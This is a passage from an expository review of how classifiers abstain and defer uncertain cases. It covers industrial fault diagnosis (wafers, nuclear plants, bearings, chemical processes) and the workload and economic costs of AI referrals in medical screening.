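A new production fault may leave a pattern that no training wafer had. Alawieh and colleagues tested this by training a network without "near-full" wafers, on which almost every chip fails. With a 50% coverage target, the network abstained on all of the near-full wafers. Without the option to abstain, it would have mislabeled them all.

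The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network also abstained on all the test wafers with random failures, a pattern it had seen in training, and on 98% of those with clusters at the edge. In total, it abstained on more than half of all wafers. An engineer would have received the new defect mixed in with thousands of familiar ones, with nothing to mark it as new. A near-full wafer is also easy for a person to recognise, whereas a subtle new pattern might resemble a known one closely enough for the network to label it confidently.

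*A framework for detecting unknown defect patterns* describes a separate check for novelty. One model learns the known patterns and flags anything else as unknown, and a second model classifies the patterns that pass. A factory could then send unknown patterns to the engineers who investigate causes and ambiguous ones to ordinary review. Chu and Chung's framework has no such check, and they list unseen defects as a problem it does not yet address.

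A change in production can also overwhelm the reviewers. Alawieh and colleagues applied a network with a target of labelling 50% of wafers to another part of WM-811K, where the defects looked different. It labelled only about 5% of the wafers. It was still 99% accurate on those, but high accuracy was easier to achieve because most wafers in that part had no pattern. Abstaining probably prevented many mistakes, but engineers who expected to review half the wafers would have had to review about 95%. Alawieh and colleagues suggest using such a drop in coverage as a signal to retrain the network.

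## Abstention in fault diagnosis of machines and process plants

A factory can set a doubtful wafer aside until an engineer has time to look at it. A pump or chemical reactor usually keeps running while somebody decides, and a fault may get worse in the meantime. The sensors also keep sending data, so a classifier that abstains now may be able to decide a minute later.

### "Don't know" in nuclear plants

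Nuclear engineers were among the first to study this problem. Dubuisson and Lavison (1980), in *Surveillance of a Nuclear Reactor by Use of a Pattern Recognition Methodology*, described a system for a research reactor that sorted measurements into two classes, according to whether the operator adjusted the reactor's power.

Naming the fault is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong. Serious faults are rare, and engineers cannot damage a working reactor to record the result, so they train classifiers on simulated faults, which include only those the simulator's designers thought of.

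Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a classifier should answer "don't-know" to any transient (a departure from steady running, such as one caused by a leak) outside its knowledge. This requires measuring how close the new data are to its training examples. The most popular neural networks of the time could not do this, and the same researchers described the weakness in the subtitle of *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, "some networks don't know that they don't know".

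They used a probabilistic neural network, which does measure closeness, on data from a simulator of the San Onofre 1 reactor in California. The basic version of this network places a bell-shaped curve around every training example and adds up the heights of the curves at the new point. Suppose the only nearby examples are a leak, 5 standard deviations from a new transient, and a pump failure, 6 standard deviations from it. At the transient, the two curves have heights of about 4 millionths and 15 billionths of their peaks. Rescaling these heights to add up to one, as a softmax would, gives the leak a probability of 99.6%, even though the original heights show that the transient resembles neither fault.

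Engineers call this kind of abstention distance rejection or novelty rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Dubuisson and others as an early example. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, later extended the approach to partly known faults. Embrechts and Benedek (2004), in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, still described "don't know" transients in nuclear plants as especially hard to identify.

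### Bearings with a fault left out of training

Much of the later research uses bearings, which hold rotating shafts in place. A sensor on the machine records vibration, and software cuts the recording into short windows. The software converts each window into statistics, such as the strength and spikiness of the vibration, or into an image of the frequencies present. A classifier then labels the window as healthy or as showing damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. The training labels usually come from bearings that researchers damaged on purpose.

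Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, trained a network on data windows of about 5 milliseconds from healthy bearings and bearings with three kinds of damage, leaving out those with damage only to a ball. In one example, an ordinary network confidently labelled a ball defect as healthy. It also labelled random noise as a combination of defects, with a probability of 1.00.

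Their alternative was a Bayesian network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. It labels each window 100 times with different weights drawn from those ranges, and the system flags the window for an expert if the answers vary too much. The table shows how well four measures of uncertainty separated unfamiliar windows from familiar ones, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance.

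| Unfamiliar input | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.994–0.999 |
| Unseen ball defect | 0.865–0.895 |
| Noisy sensor | 0.994–0.999 |
| Sensor with a constant offset | 0.905–0.953 |
| Sensor whose readings drift | 0.862–0.915 |
| Sensor that exaggerates its readings | 0.823–0.907 |

Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to how well a system will detect a new fault. Entropy was the best measure for the unseen ball defect but the worst for three of the four sensor faults, so the choice of measure depends on whether engineers expect new defects or sensor faults. The ball defect was not entirely new, because one training class combined damage to the ball with damage to both rings.

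Other researchers used ensembles, whose networks often disagree about inputs unlike their training data (for example, Han and Li, 2022, *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis*). *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning* (2024) applied uncertainty estimates to a gearbox and to gears from an aircraft engine, and people stepped in when the model failed.

*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these approaches by leaving out each bearing condition in turn. The best ensemble caught 97.5% of the unseen data but needlessly rejected 10.3% of the known data. With a different threshold, it caught 89.1% and rejected only 1.8%. The researchers tuned that threshold using examples of unseen faults, which a plant would not have for a fault nobody has recorded.

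### The Tennessee Eastman process

In a chemical plant, the classifier receives temperatures, pressures, flows and other measurements taken over a window of time. Researchers often test such classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with six operating modes that differ in product mix and production rate.

Changes in operating mode make new faults harder to recognise. The same fault can produce a different cluster of data in each mode, and a single boundary drawn around both clusters also encloses the space between them. A new fault whose data fall in that space is mistaken for the known fault.

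Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, gave each known condition a separate cluster for each operating mode. Their system picks the most likely known condition for a new sample, then measures the sample's distance to the centre of that condition's nearest cluster. It labels the sample "unknown" if this distance is extreme compared with the largest distances among training examples.

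The system was trained on normal operation and 12 faults and tested on those conditions plus one unseen fault. Over 18 combinations of modes and faults, it missed an average of 1.28% of the unseen-fault data and needlessly rejected 1.12% of the known data. Six existing methods, including the top softmax probability, rejected between 1% and 2% of the known data but missed more than half of the unseen-fault data on average.

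The results behind these averages varied widely between faults. With the softmax score, overall accuracy was 92% to 95% when the unseen fault was the loss of a raw material, but 57% to 93% when it was a fault of unspecified cause. A little over two-fifths of the test data came from the unseen fault, so a system that recognised every known condition and missed the new fault completely would score roughly 57%. A fault produces many windows, so detecting half of them could be enough to alert somebody, but a fault that resembles a known condition in every window might never cause an alert.

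Li and colleagues also ran tests on a real heating and cooling rig at their university, leaving one of two blockages out of training. Their system was 99.7% accurate. But one of the existing methods reached 99.5% after averaging only 74% on the simulated plant, so a method's result on one plant is a poor guide to its result on another.

The number of false "unknown" answers also depends on how rare new faults are. The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical case in which 10 of every 10,000 windows come from a new fault.

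| System | New-fault windows caught, of 10 | Known windows rejected, of 9,990 | Share of "unknown" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalayer and colleagues, ensemble | 9.8 | 1,029 | 1 in 107 |
| Jalayer and colleagues, tuned threshold | 8.9 | 180 | 1 in 21 |
| Li and colleagues, simulated plant | 9.9 | 112 | 1 in 12 |

### Changes of load and speed

A machine's data can also differ from a classifier's training data because the machine is running at a new load or speed. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) trained three models on bearing data from some loads or speeds and tested them on a load or speed that was not in the training data. They averaged the models' probabilities to get a joint prediction.

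Accuracy stayed high on unseen loads, at 100% on three of the four and 92% on the fourth, although the shaft speed varied by only about 4% across these tests. In a separate set of recordings made at 600, 800 and 1,000 revolutions per minute, accuracy on the unseen speed was 25%, 27% and 41%, whereas always answering "healthy" would have been right about half the time. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the models misclassified 79% of healthy windows as faulty.

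Abstention left many errors in place. When the models withheld the half of their answers with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose from 41% to 56%. Even if an engineer diagnosed the withheld half perfectly, 22% of all windows would still have the wrong label. The simplest of the three models did better alone, with 57.9% accuracy on all windows, but abstaining on half of them did not improve its accuracy, which was 57.5% on the rest. Its accuracy did vary with coverage, so its confidence score ranked some errors well.

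The test used only four recordings for each speed, and each window covered at most a third of a turn of the shaft. Longer windows might give better results. Still, the comparison shows how misleading an easier test can be, since an earlier version of the same system was 83% accurate on windows from speeds it had already seen.

A classifier's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) compares several methods on bearing faults. In one unfamiliar condition, some were right only about 53% of the time and had a calibration error of about 45 percentage points, which implies an average confidence of about 98%. The most accurate method in that condition reached 88%, with a calibration error of 6 points. In another condition, every method was almost perfect, so testing only that condition would not have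 revealed the problem.

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible faults, but that set cannot include a new type of failure that is not among its labels. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies the method to the electrical circuits that detect trains, and reports that its sets met a 99% target for including the true fault across all ten known failure types. A short list of likely faults can help a maintenance team plan a repair.

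*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that the target can also hold on average while errors are concentrated in operating states with few examples. It proposes measuring how much of a machine's operation falls in such states, using an approach based on Good–Turing estimation. In its simplest form, Good–Turing estimation divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. If 1,000 hours of records include 20 operating states that each occurred for a single hour, the estimated chance that the next hour brings a new state is about 2%. Engineers can calculate this before training a classifier, but it covers only states that they can define and count.

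### Who decides while the machine runs

A classifier can pass an uncertain diagnosis to an operator or engineer, to another diagnostic method, or to an automatic control that puts the machine in a safe state. Shutting the machine down is a form of deferral because it gives people time to find the fault without the risk of it getting worse.

Waiting for an engineer costs more when a fault develops quickly. Suppose a breakdown costs $500,000, a controlled shutdown and repair costs $40,000, and an inspection of the running machine costs $500. Assume that inspections are always right and that an ignored fault always ends in a breakdown. If *p* is the probability of a fault and *q* is the chance that a faulty machine breaks down before the inspection, the expected costs are:

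- keep running without an inspection: 500,000 × *p*
- shut down now: 40,000
- inspect while running: 500 + *p* × [500,000 × *q* + 40,000 × (1 − *q*)]

| Chance of breakdown before inspection | Keep running if *p* is below | Inspect if *p* is between | Shut down if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.12% and 46% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.22% | 0.22% and 15% | 15% |

If inspection takes longer, the machine needs to be shut down earlier. Using one confidence threshold for every machine in a plant ignores how quickly different faults cause damage. A crack may grow over months, while a loss of cooling can do damage in minutes.

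Stopping is not always safe, however. An aircraft engine cannot simply stop in flight, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. The safe state may then be reduced power or a switch to backup equipment. A false alarm in these cases causes some lost output or wear instead of a full stop, which can justify acting at a lower probability of a fault.

Another diagnostic method is often cheaper than a shutdown or an engineer's inspection, but it helps only if it can diagnose cases that the classifier can't. A damaged bearing produces repeated impacts at a rate that engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found that three features based on these rates separated most fault types with 99.6% accuracy on the recordings with different loads. The features worked less well on the recordings with different speeds, where a second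 method was most needed.

More data from the same sensor can also settle a doubtful case. Bartal and colleagues improved accuracy by combining successive classifications of the same transient. This works when individual windows of data are noisy. But if the fault is new, every later window may be just as unfamiliar to the classifier, and waiting gives the fault more time to develop.

### When operators stop answering

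An operator who receives "unsure" alerts must also handle the plant's ordinary alarms. EEMUA, an industry association whose alarm guidance is widely used, considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day for one operator position.

Even a small rejection rate can produce many times more referrals than that allowance permits. Suppose one operator oversees 100 machines and a classifier checks each of them once a minute, making 144,000 checks a day.

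| Known data needlessly rejected | False "unsure" alerts a day | Alerts a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 14,832 | 10.3 |
| 1.8% | 2,592 | 1.8 |
| 1.12% | 1,613 | 1.1 |
| 0.05% | 72 | 0.05 |

Only the last rate fits within the guidance, and it uses half the allowance. At 1.12%, an operator who had time for 144 alerts and chose them at random would check about 9% of all alerts, leaving most of those caused by real faults unanswered. A faulty machine whose alert goes unanswered counts as a miss, as does a referred patient who never attends. The system as a whole could therefore miss most new faults even if its classifier catches 99% of them.

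Plants can reduce the number of alerts by alerting only after several uncertain windows in a row or by combining alerts from the same machine. If each window had an independent 1.12% chance of rejection, requiring three in a row would leave less than one false alert a day. But successive windows from one machine resemble each other, so the real reduction would be smaller. Requiring several windows also delays every genuine alert.

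Averages also understate operators' workload during an emergency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Those were ordinary alarms, but a classifier that abstains could add to them in a similar emergency. When a plant upset changes the speed or load of many machines at once, their data become unfamiliar to the classifier at the same time, so its "unsure" alerts would arrive when operators have the least time for them.

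An alert should go to someone who can act on it in time. A slowly developing bearing fault can go on a maintenance engineer's list for the next day, while an unfamiliar change in reactor temperature may need an operator or an automatic response within minutes. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system for the motors that move railway switches, which shows the maintenance team the type of fault, a confidence level and the original signal.

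### Counting failures and downtime

The experiments described here show whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar data, mostly from simulations or deliberately damaged parts. None of them counted accidents, missed failures or hours of downtime in a working plant, and none measured how quickly anyone responded or whether the response was right.

A field study would need to check for faults in machines that triggered no alert. Otherwise it would miss breakdowns that follow a "healthy" result, the industrial equivalent of interval cancers. Engineers could record every unexpected failure and, during scheduled overhauls, check for damage the classifier missed. For each "unsure" alert, they would also record the response time, the cause and any production lost to an unnecessary stop.

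A company could isolate the effect of abstention by giving some sites a classifier that always names a condition and others the same classifier with the option to abstain. The trial would need many machines. If 1% of machines break down unexpectedly each year, a one-year trial with 1,000 machines in each group would have about 10 breakdowns in the group without abstention. Even if abstention halved that number, the difference between 10 and 5 could easily be due to chance. Several companies could get more data by pooling their records, or a company could run the trial for longer. Alerts and unnecessary shutdowns are more common than breakdowns, so a company could measure how abstention affects shutdowns and time spent on alerts much sooner than it could measure a reduction in breakdowns.

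## What the extra referrals cost

A referral takes somebody's time whether or not it prevents an error. It may also lead to further tests, a trip to a hospital and days of waiting.

### Added work or saved work

Whether a referral counts as added or saved work depends on who would otherwise have decided the case. In the worked example at the start, the model refers 2,000 of 10,000 people, which is 2,000 more reviews than if the model decided every case but 8,000 fewer than if a clinician saw everyone. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found that software handled an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays without a radiologist. At that rate, a hospital that now reads every X-ray would have 42% fewer to read, while one that had hoped to automate everything would still have to read 58%.

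The choice can also turn a saving into a cost. In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) simulated women invited to UK breast screening from age 50 and compared four ways of reading their mammograms. The right-hand column is calculated from their results.

| Who reads the mammograms | Lifetime cost per woman, compared with two human readers | Compared with AI alone |
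|---|---|---|
| Two humans | – | +£160 |
| One human and AI | −£31 | +£128 |
| Two humans and AI | +£73 | +£232 |
| AI alone | −£160 | – |

Keeping one human reader therefore saves £31 or costs £128. For the £128, the model predicts 29 fewer breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women than with AI alone.

The alternative to a classifier is sometimes a clinician who already refers some cases. According to *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, trainee gynaecologists send most newly found lesions to an expert, while experienced ones send only uncertain or suspicious cases. An AI with a fixed referral rate could send experts fewer cases than trainees do, but more than experienced gynaecologists do.

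A reported reduction in referrals may also be hypothetical. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, software flagged 271 of 1,051 patients, including all 25 who needed referral. The researchers describe the remaining 74% as a potential reduction in referrals, not a measured one.

### Timing the extra reviews

The GEMINI study, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial AI on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland, all of whom also had ordinary double reading. If the AI recommended a recall and the readers had not, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious area marked, while a colleague timed them with a stopwatch. Disagreement triggered these reviews rather than low confidence, but the timings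 still show how much work a second look takes.

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |

The reviews took about 12 hours in total, estimated from the midpoint of each time band. With two or three readers present, that is 24 to 35 hours of staff time, or two to three hours for each extra cancer found. Readers could dismiss most cases quickly, often because earlier mammograms showed the same feature. Of the 55 women recalled, 44 did not have cancer.

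The last few cancers took much more work to find. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have prompted 896 reviews and 45 recalls, and readers would have found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh therefore took another 449 reviews and 10 recalls.

de Vries and colleagues also simulated workflows in which the AI replaced some second readings. The table shows changes from ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers.

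| Workflow | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews only | +6% | +11.3% | +11 |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both see nothing suspicious | −37% | −12.2% | no change |
| Both of the above | −31% | −0.8% | +11 |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −44% | −5.8% | −1 |

The same extra reviews count as added work in one workflow and as part of a large saving in another. The workload figures assume one reader for each extra review, but the study used two or three. The combined workflow would then save 25% of readings with two readers or 19% with three, instead of 31%. The AI could not read roughly a tenth of the exams, so the saving across all women would be smaller still.

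### How recalls use up the time saved

Reading a mammogram takes so little time that a modest rise in recalls can cancel the time saved by removing a reader. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated this effect for Norway's screening programme, which performed about 247,000 exams in 2024. It assumed one minute per reading and one hour of radiologist time per recalled woman.

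Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 working years, or about 4.5% of radiologists' work at Norway's breast centres. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take about 4.5 working years. By these figures, the extra assessments would use up all the time saved at a recall rate of about 4.9%, because each extra recall takes as much time as AI saves on 60 exams.

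The 5.5% rate is a deliberately unfavourable scenario. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports a trial in which readings fell by 63.6% and the recall rate rose by 0.7 percentage points. Based on the Norwegian times for readings and recalls, the extra recalls would use up about a third of the time saved by doing fewer readings.

### Referring too many cases

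More referrals can also mean more errors, as *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) shows. The study used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each patient's images, so the researchers could calculate the combined accuracy of AI and doctors at any referral rate.

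Doctors did better than the AI on the cases where it was least certain, and worse on those where it was most certain. Referring the least certain cases to doctors therefore reduced errors at first. Errors are lowest when referrals stop at the point where the AI and the doctors are equally likely to be wrong. Referring more cases adds errors, because the doctors are more likely than the AI to get those cases wrong. If the hospital also counts the time and money spent on reviews, it should stop sooner.

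The best referral rate was 40% with one method of estimating uncertainty and 5% with another. Neither rate is reliable enough for a clinic to copy, because the test included only 278 patients and the methods performed almost equally well when averaged over a wide range of referral rates. Accuracy probably changes little near the best rate, so a hospital could refer fewer patients without losing much accuracy.

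The best referral rate also changed with the setting, and unfamiliar hospitals and machines generally required more referrals than familiar ones. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work in a new setting. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, AI and doctors together still scored about 4% higher on F1 than either alone, and used 75% less of the doctors' time than having doctors assess everyone. However, the doctors made their assessments without knowing that an AI had deferred, so the results share the weakness of other simulations.

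### Economic models of breast screening

The predicted savings depend heavily on the assumed price of a human reading. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) and *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled programmes similar to the one in the UK study. The table gives costs per woman over many years of screening, compared with using two human readers.

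| Country | One human reading | AI, per exam | Human readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £25.11 | £5.91 | saves £31 | saves £160 |
| Sweden | €2.70 | €1.90 | saves €59 | – |
| Singapore | S$17.50 | S$5 | saves S$32 | costs S$135 more |

The British price looks too high. It would pay for roughly 20 minutes of a radiologist's time at the salary Hill and Roadevin use, but de Vries and colleagues cite an average reading time of 59 seconds. The price includes allowances for arbitration and staff mix, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. At a price closer to the Swedish one, the AI would cost more than the reading it replaced.

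Hill and Roadevin estimate a 100% probability that AI alone is the most cost-effective option, although they are unsure whether it improves health. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality, and value one QALY at £20,000. The confidence interval for AI alone runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094. Even the largest loss in that range is valued at only £15, far less than the £160 saved. The 100% probability therefore results from the assumed saving on readers, not from evidence that patients would do as well.

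In the Swedish model, two readers review 30% of exams and one reader reviews the rest. Over a lifetime of screening 1,000 women, this avoids 11,810 readings and saves €20,703, but the AI licence costs €20,840. The programme therefore costs slightly more, and the overall predicted saving comes entirely from cheaper cancer treatment.

That saving depends on a questionable assumption by Lyth and colleagues that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screens, which would roughly halve the number of interval cancers. In the MASAI results published six months later, interval cancers fell by only 12%, and the fall could have been due to chance. If many of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screen or would never have caused harm, the saving shrinks or disappears.

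In Singapore, AI alone was the most expensive option, even though each scan cost S$30 less than with two radiologists. In a simulated group of 10,000 women, it raised 4,097 false alarms, compared with 1,225 when a radiologist worked with the AI, and the extra follow-up tests cost more than the cheaper readings saved. But AI alone missed fewer cancers, 85 compared with 131 for a radiologist working with the AI.

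In a US model of mammogram screening, having AI refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to radiologists cost less than using radiologists alone or AI alone (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*). Referral cut costs by up to 30.1%, according to a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release. The model included the costs of follow-up tests and possible lawsuits, and its accuracy figures came from a 2016–17 AI competition. Referral worked best where breast cancer was uncommon or moderately common.

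### Why a human check can cost less than automation

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) also found that retinal screening cost less when people reviewed some of the photographs than when AI worked alone. Their model, in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, used data from 39,006 people with diabetes in Singapore. Screening cost $77 per patient per year with human graders, $66 with AI alone, and $62 when AI checked every photograph and people reviewed only those it flagged.

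The difference came from false alarms. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) lists a specificity of 81.8% for AI alone and 99.6% with the human check, so the check prevented about 18 specialist visits for every 100 people who did not need referral. *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* (Muoio) reports that the combined system still cut grading costs by 74%, but that the result might not hold where wages differ from those in Singapore.

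The model may overestimate the accuracy of the human check. It uses a sensitivity of 89.9% for all three systems, which implies that graders never wrongly dismiss a patient whom the AI has correctly flagged. If graders missed the same share of these patients as they do when working alone, the combined sensitivity would be about 81%, and some of the savings on specialists would come from failing to refer patients who have the disease.

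Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 economic evaluations of AI for retinal screening, most of them favourable. About a third reported financial conflicts of interest, and many took too little account of ungradable photographs. The results also depend on what AI is compared with. In Shanghai, AI screening cost $9.60 and remote human grading $10.10, but AI was not cost-effective in a model that assumed the human graders were always right. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* describes the economic evidence for other eye diseases as more variable.

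### What patients pay

A referral can cost a patient more than the original test cost the health service. In an Oslo pilot included in the review, the AI test cost $33, while transport and an hour of the patient's time came to $97. In a Chinese model by Wang and colleagues, screening cost $3.52, and travel and lost income came to $7.13.

These costs affect how many patients a programme should refer. Wang and colleagues found that the most cost-effective algorithm had a specificity of 77.5% in cities and 85.6% in rural areas. It would wrongly refer 22 or 23 of every 100 healthy people in cities, but only about 14 in rural areas, where a wasted journey costs more. The rural setting also had a lower sensitivity, 94.7% instead of 96.9%, so rural patients faced a higher risk of a missed diagnosis.

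Recalled women may also need further tests. In the UK model, an ultrasound costs the health service £68 and a biopsy around £370 to £400. Ahsen says follow-up often takes weeks, during which women worry that they have cancer. Hill and Roadevin included a loss of quality of life for each false alarm, but did not model any wider effect of AI on anxiety or attendance. A programme could record how long each referred patient waits and ask about anxiety before and after the result.

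### Small increases and long queues

Waiting times can rise sharply when reviewers are already busy. Suppose a team can review an average of 110 cases a day. If referrals arrive at random, review times vary randomly and the team takes cases in order, the standard formula for a single queue is:

**average time from referral to decision = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily referrals)**

| Referrals a day | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
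|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 working days | 10 |
| 105 | 0.2 working days | 21 |
| 108 | 0.5 working days | 54 |
| 109 | 1 working day | 109 |
| 112 | keeps rising | grows by 2 a day |

An 8% increase in referrals, from 100 to 108 a day, makes the average time five times as long. Harder cases can have the same effect. If referrals stay at 100 a day but each review takes 8% longer, capacity falls to about 102 a day and the average time again rises to about half a day.

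Changes of this size happen in practice. The AI in GEMINI flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in earlier data from the same centre. A software update to the mammography machines or ordinary variation may explain the increase. The same relative increase would raise the referrals to the team described above from 100 a day to 112, more than it could ever clear. Adding staff may be difficult. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortage of consultant radiologists in the UK, which could reach 39% by 2029.

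Total waiting time also grows faster than the queue does. In the cost formula that Saketos and colleagues use, it grows roughly with the square of the queue's length. If a reviewer finishes one case an hour and no more arrive, a queue of 10 cases causes 55 hours of waiting in total, and a queue of 20 causes 210.

The queue-based threshold that Saketos and colleagues derive limits such delays. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a similar rule for moderators of online posts, again assuming that reviewers are always right. But referring fewer cases at busy times leaves more doubtful ones to the model, so shorter waits may lead to more errors. Hospitals that use such a rule should therefore track the model's errors at busy and quiet times separately. In a factory, the same rule could leave a new fault unchecked during a burst of alarms.

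### Referrals per error averted

The table brings together the studies whose figures allow the calculation. Except in GEMINI, the alternative is a model that decides every case itself.

| Study and task | If reviewers never err | With fallible or real reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Alshamlan, brain scans | 1.5 | – |
| Xie and colleagues, retinal photographs | about 1.6 (false alarms only) | – |
| Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, gut images | 2.7 | – |
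| Mahin and Li, skin lesions, 20% referred | 3.2 | 9 (80% accuracy assumed) |
| Butt and colleagues, solder defects and device reports | 3 to 4 | – |
| Alawieh and colleagues, wafer maps, 75% target | about 4 | – |
| Chu and Chung, wafer maps | about 4 | – |
| Olsson and colleagues, ordinary prostate biopsies | about 13 | about 18 (2% error rate assumed) |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, mammograms, one reader | – | about 6 (past decisions) |
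| Dvijotham and colleagues, mammograms, two readers | – | about 11 (past decisions) |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, tuberculosis X-rays | – | at least 5, 13 and 16 for three products (past decisions, false alarms only) |
| de Vries and colleagues, extra mammogram reviews | – | 122 per cancer found (live reviews) |

Most of the low referral figures assume a reviewer who makes no mistakes. In the skin study, if the reviewer is 80% accurate, the number of referrals needed nearly triples.

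A low number of referrals per error averted can reflect a weaker model, because a model that makes more mistakes gives reviewers more to correct. This is why the prostate system, which made only 14 errors in 794 biopsies, needs more referrals per error averted than the weaker gut detector. The work per referral also varies, from a glance at a wafer map to a pathologist's examination of a biopsy.

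GEMINI's figure is much higher because two radiologists had already read every mammogram, so few cancers remained to be found. The figure also counts only missed cancers as errors. If recalls of women without cancer count too, the extra reviews removed 11 errors and added 44. A screening programme might still choose the extra reviews if it gives missed cancers enough weight.

The two CoDoC mammogram figures combine missed cancers with false alarms. Deferring to one reader reduces false alarms but slightly increases missed cancers compared with the AI alone. Deferring to two readers reduces missed cancers by about one for every 600 women referred.
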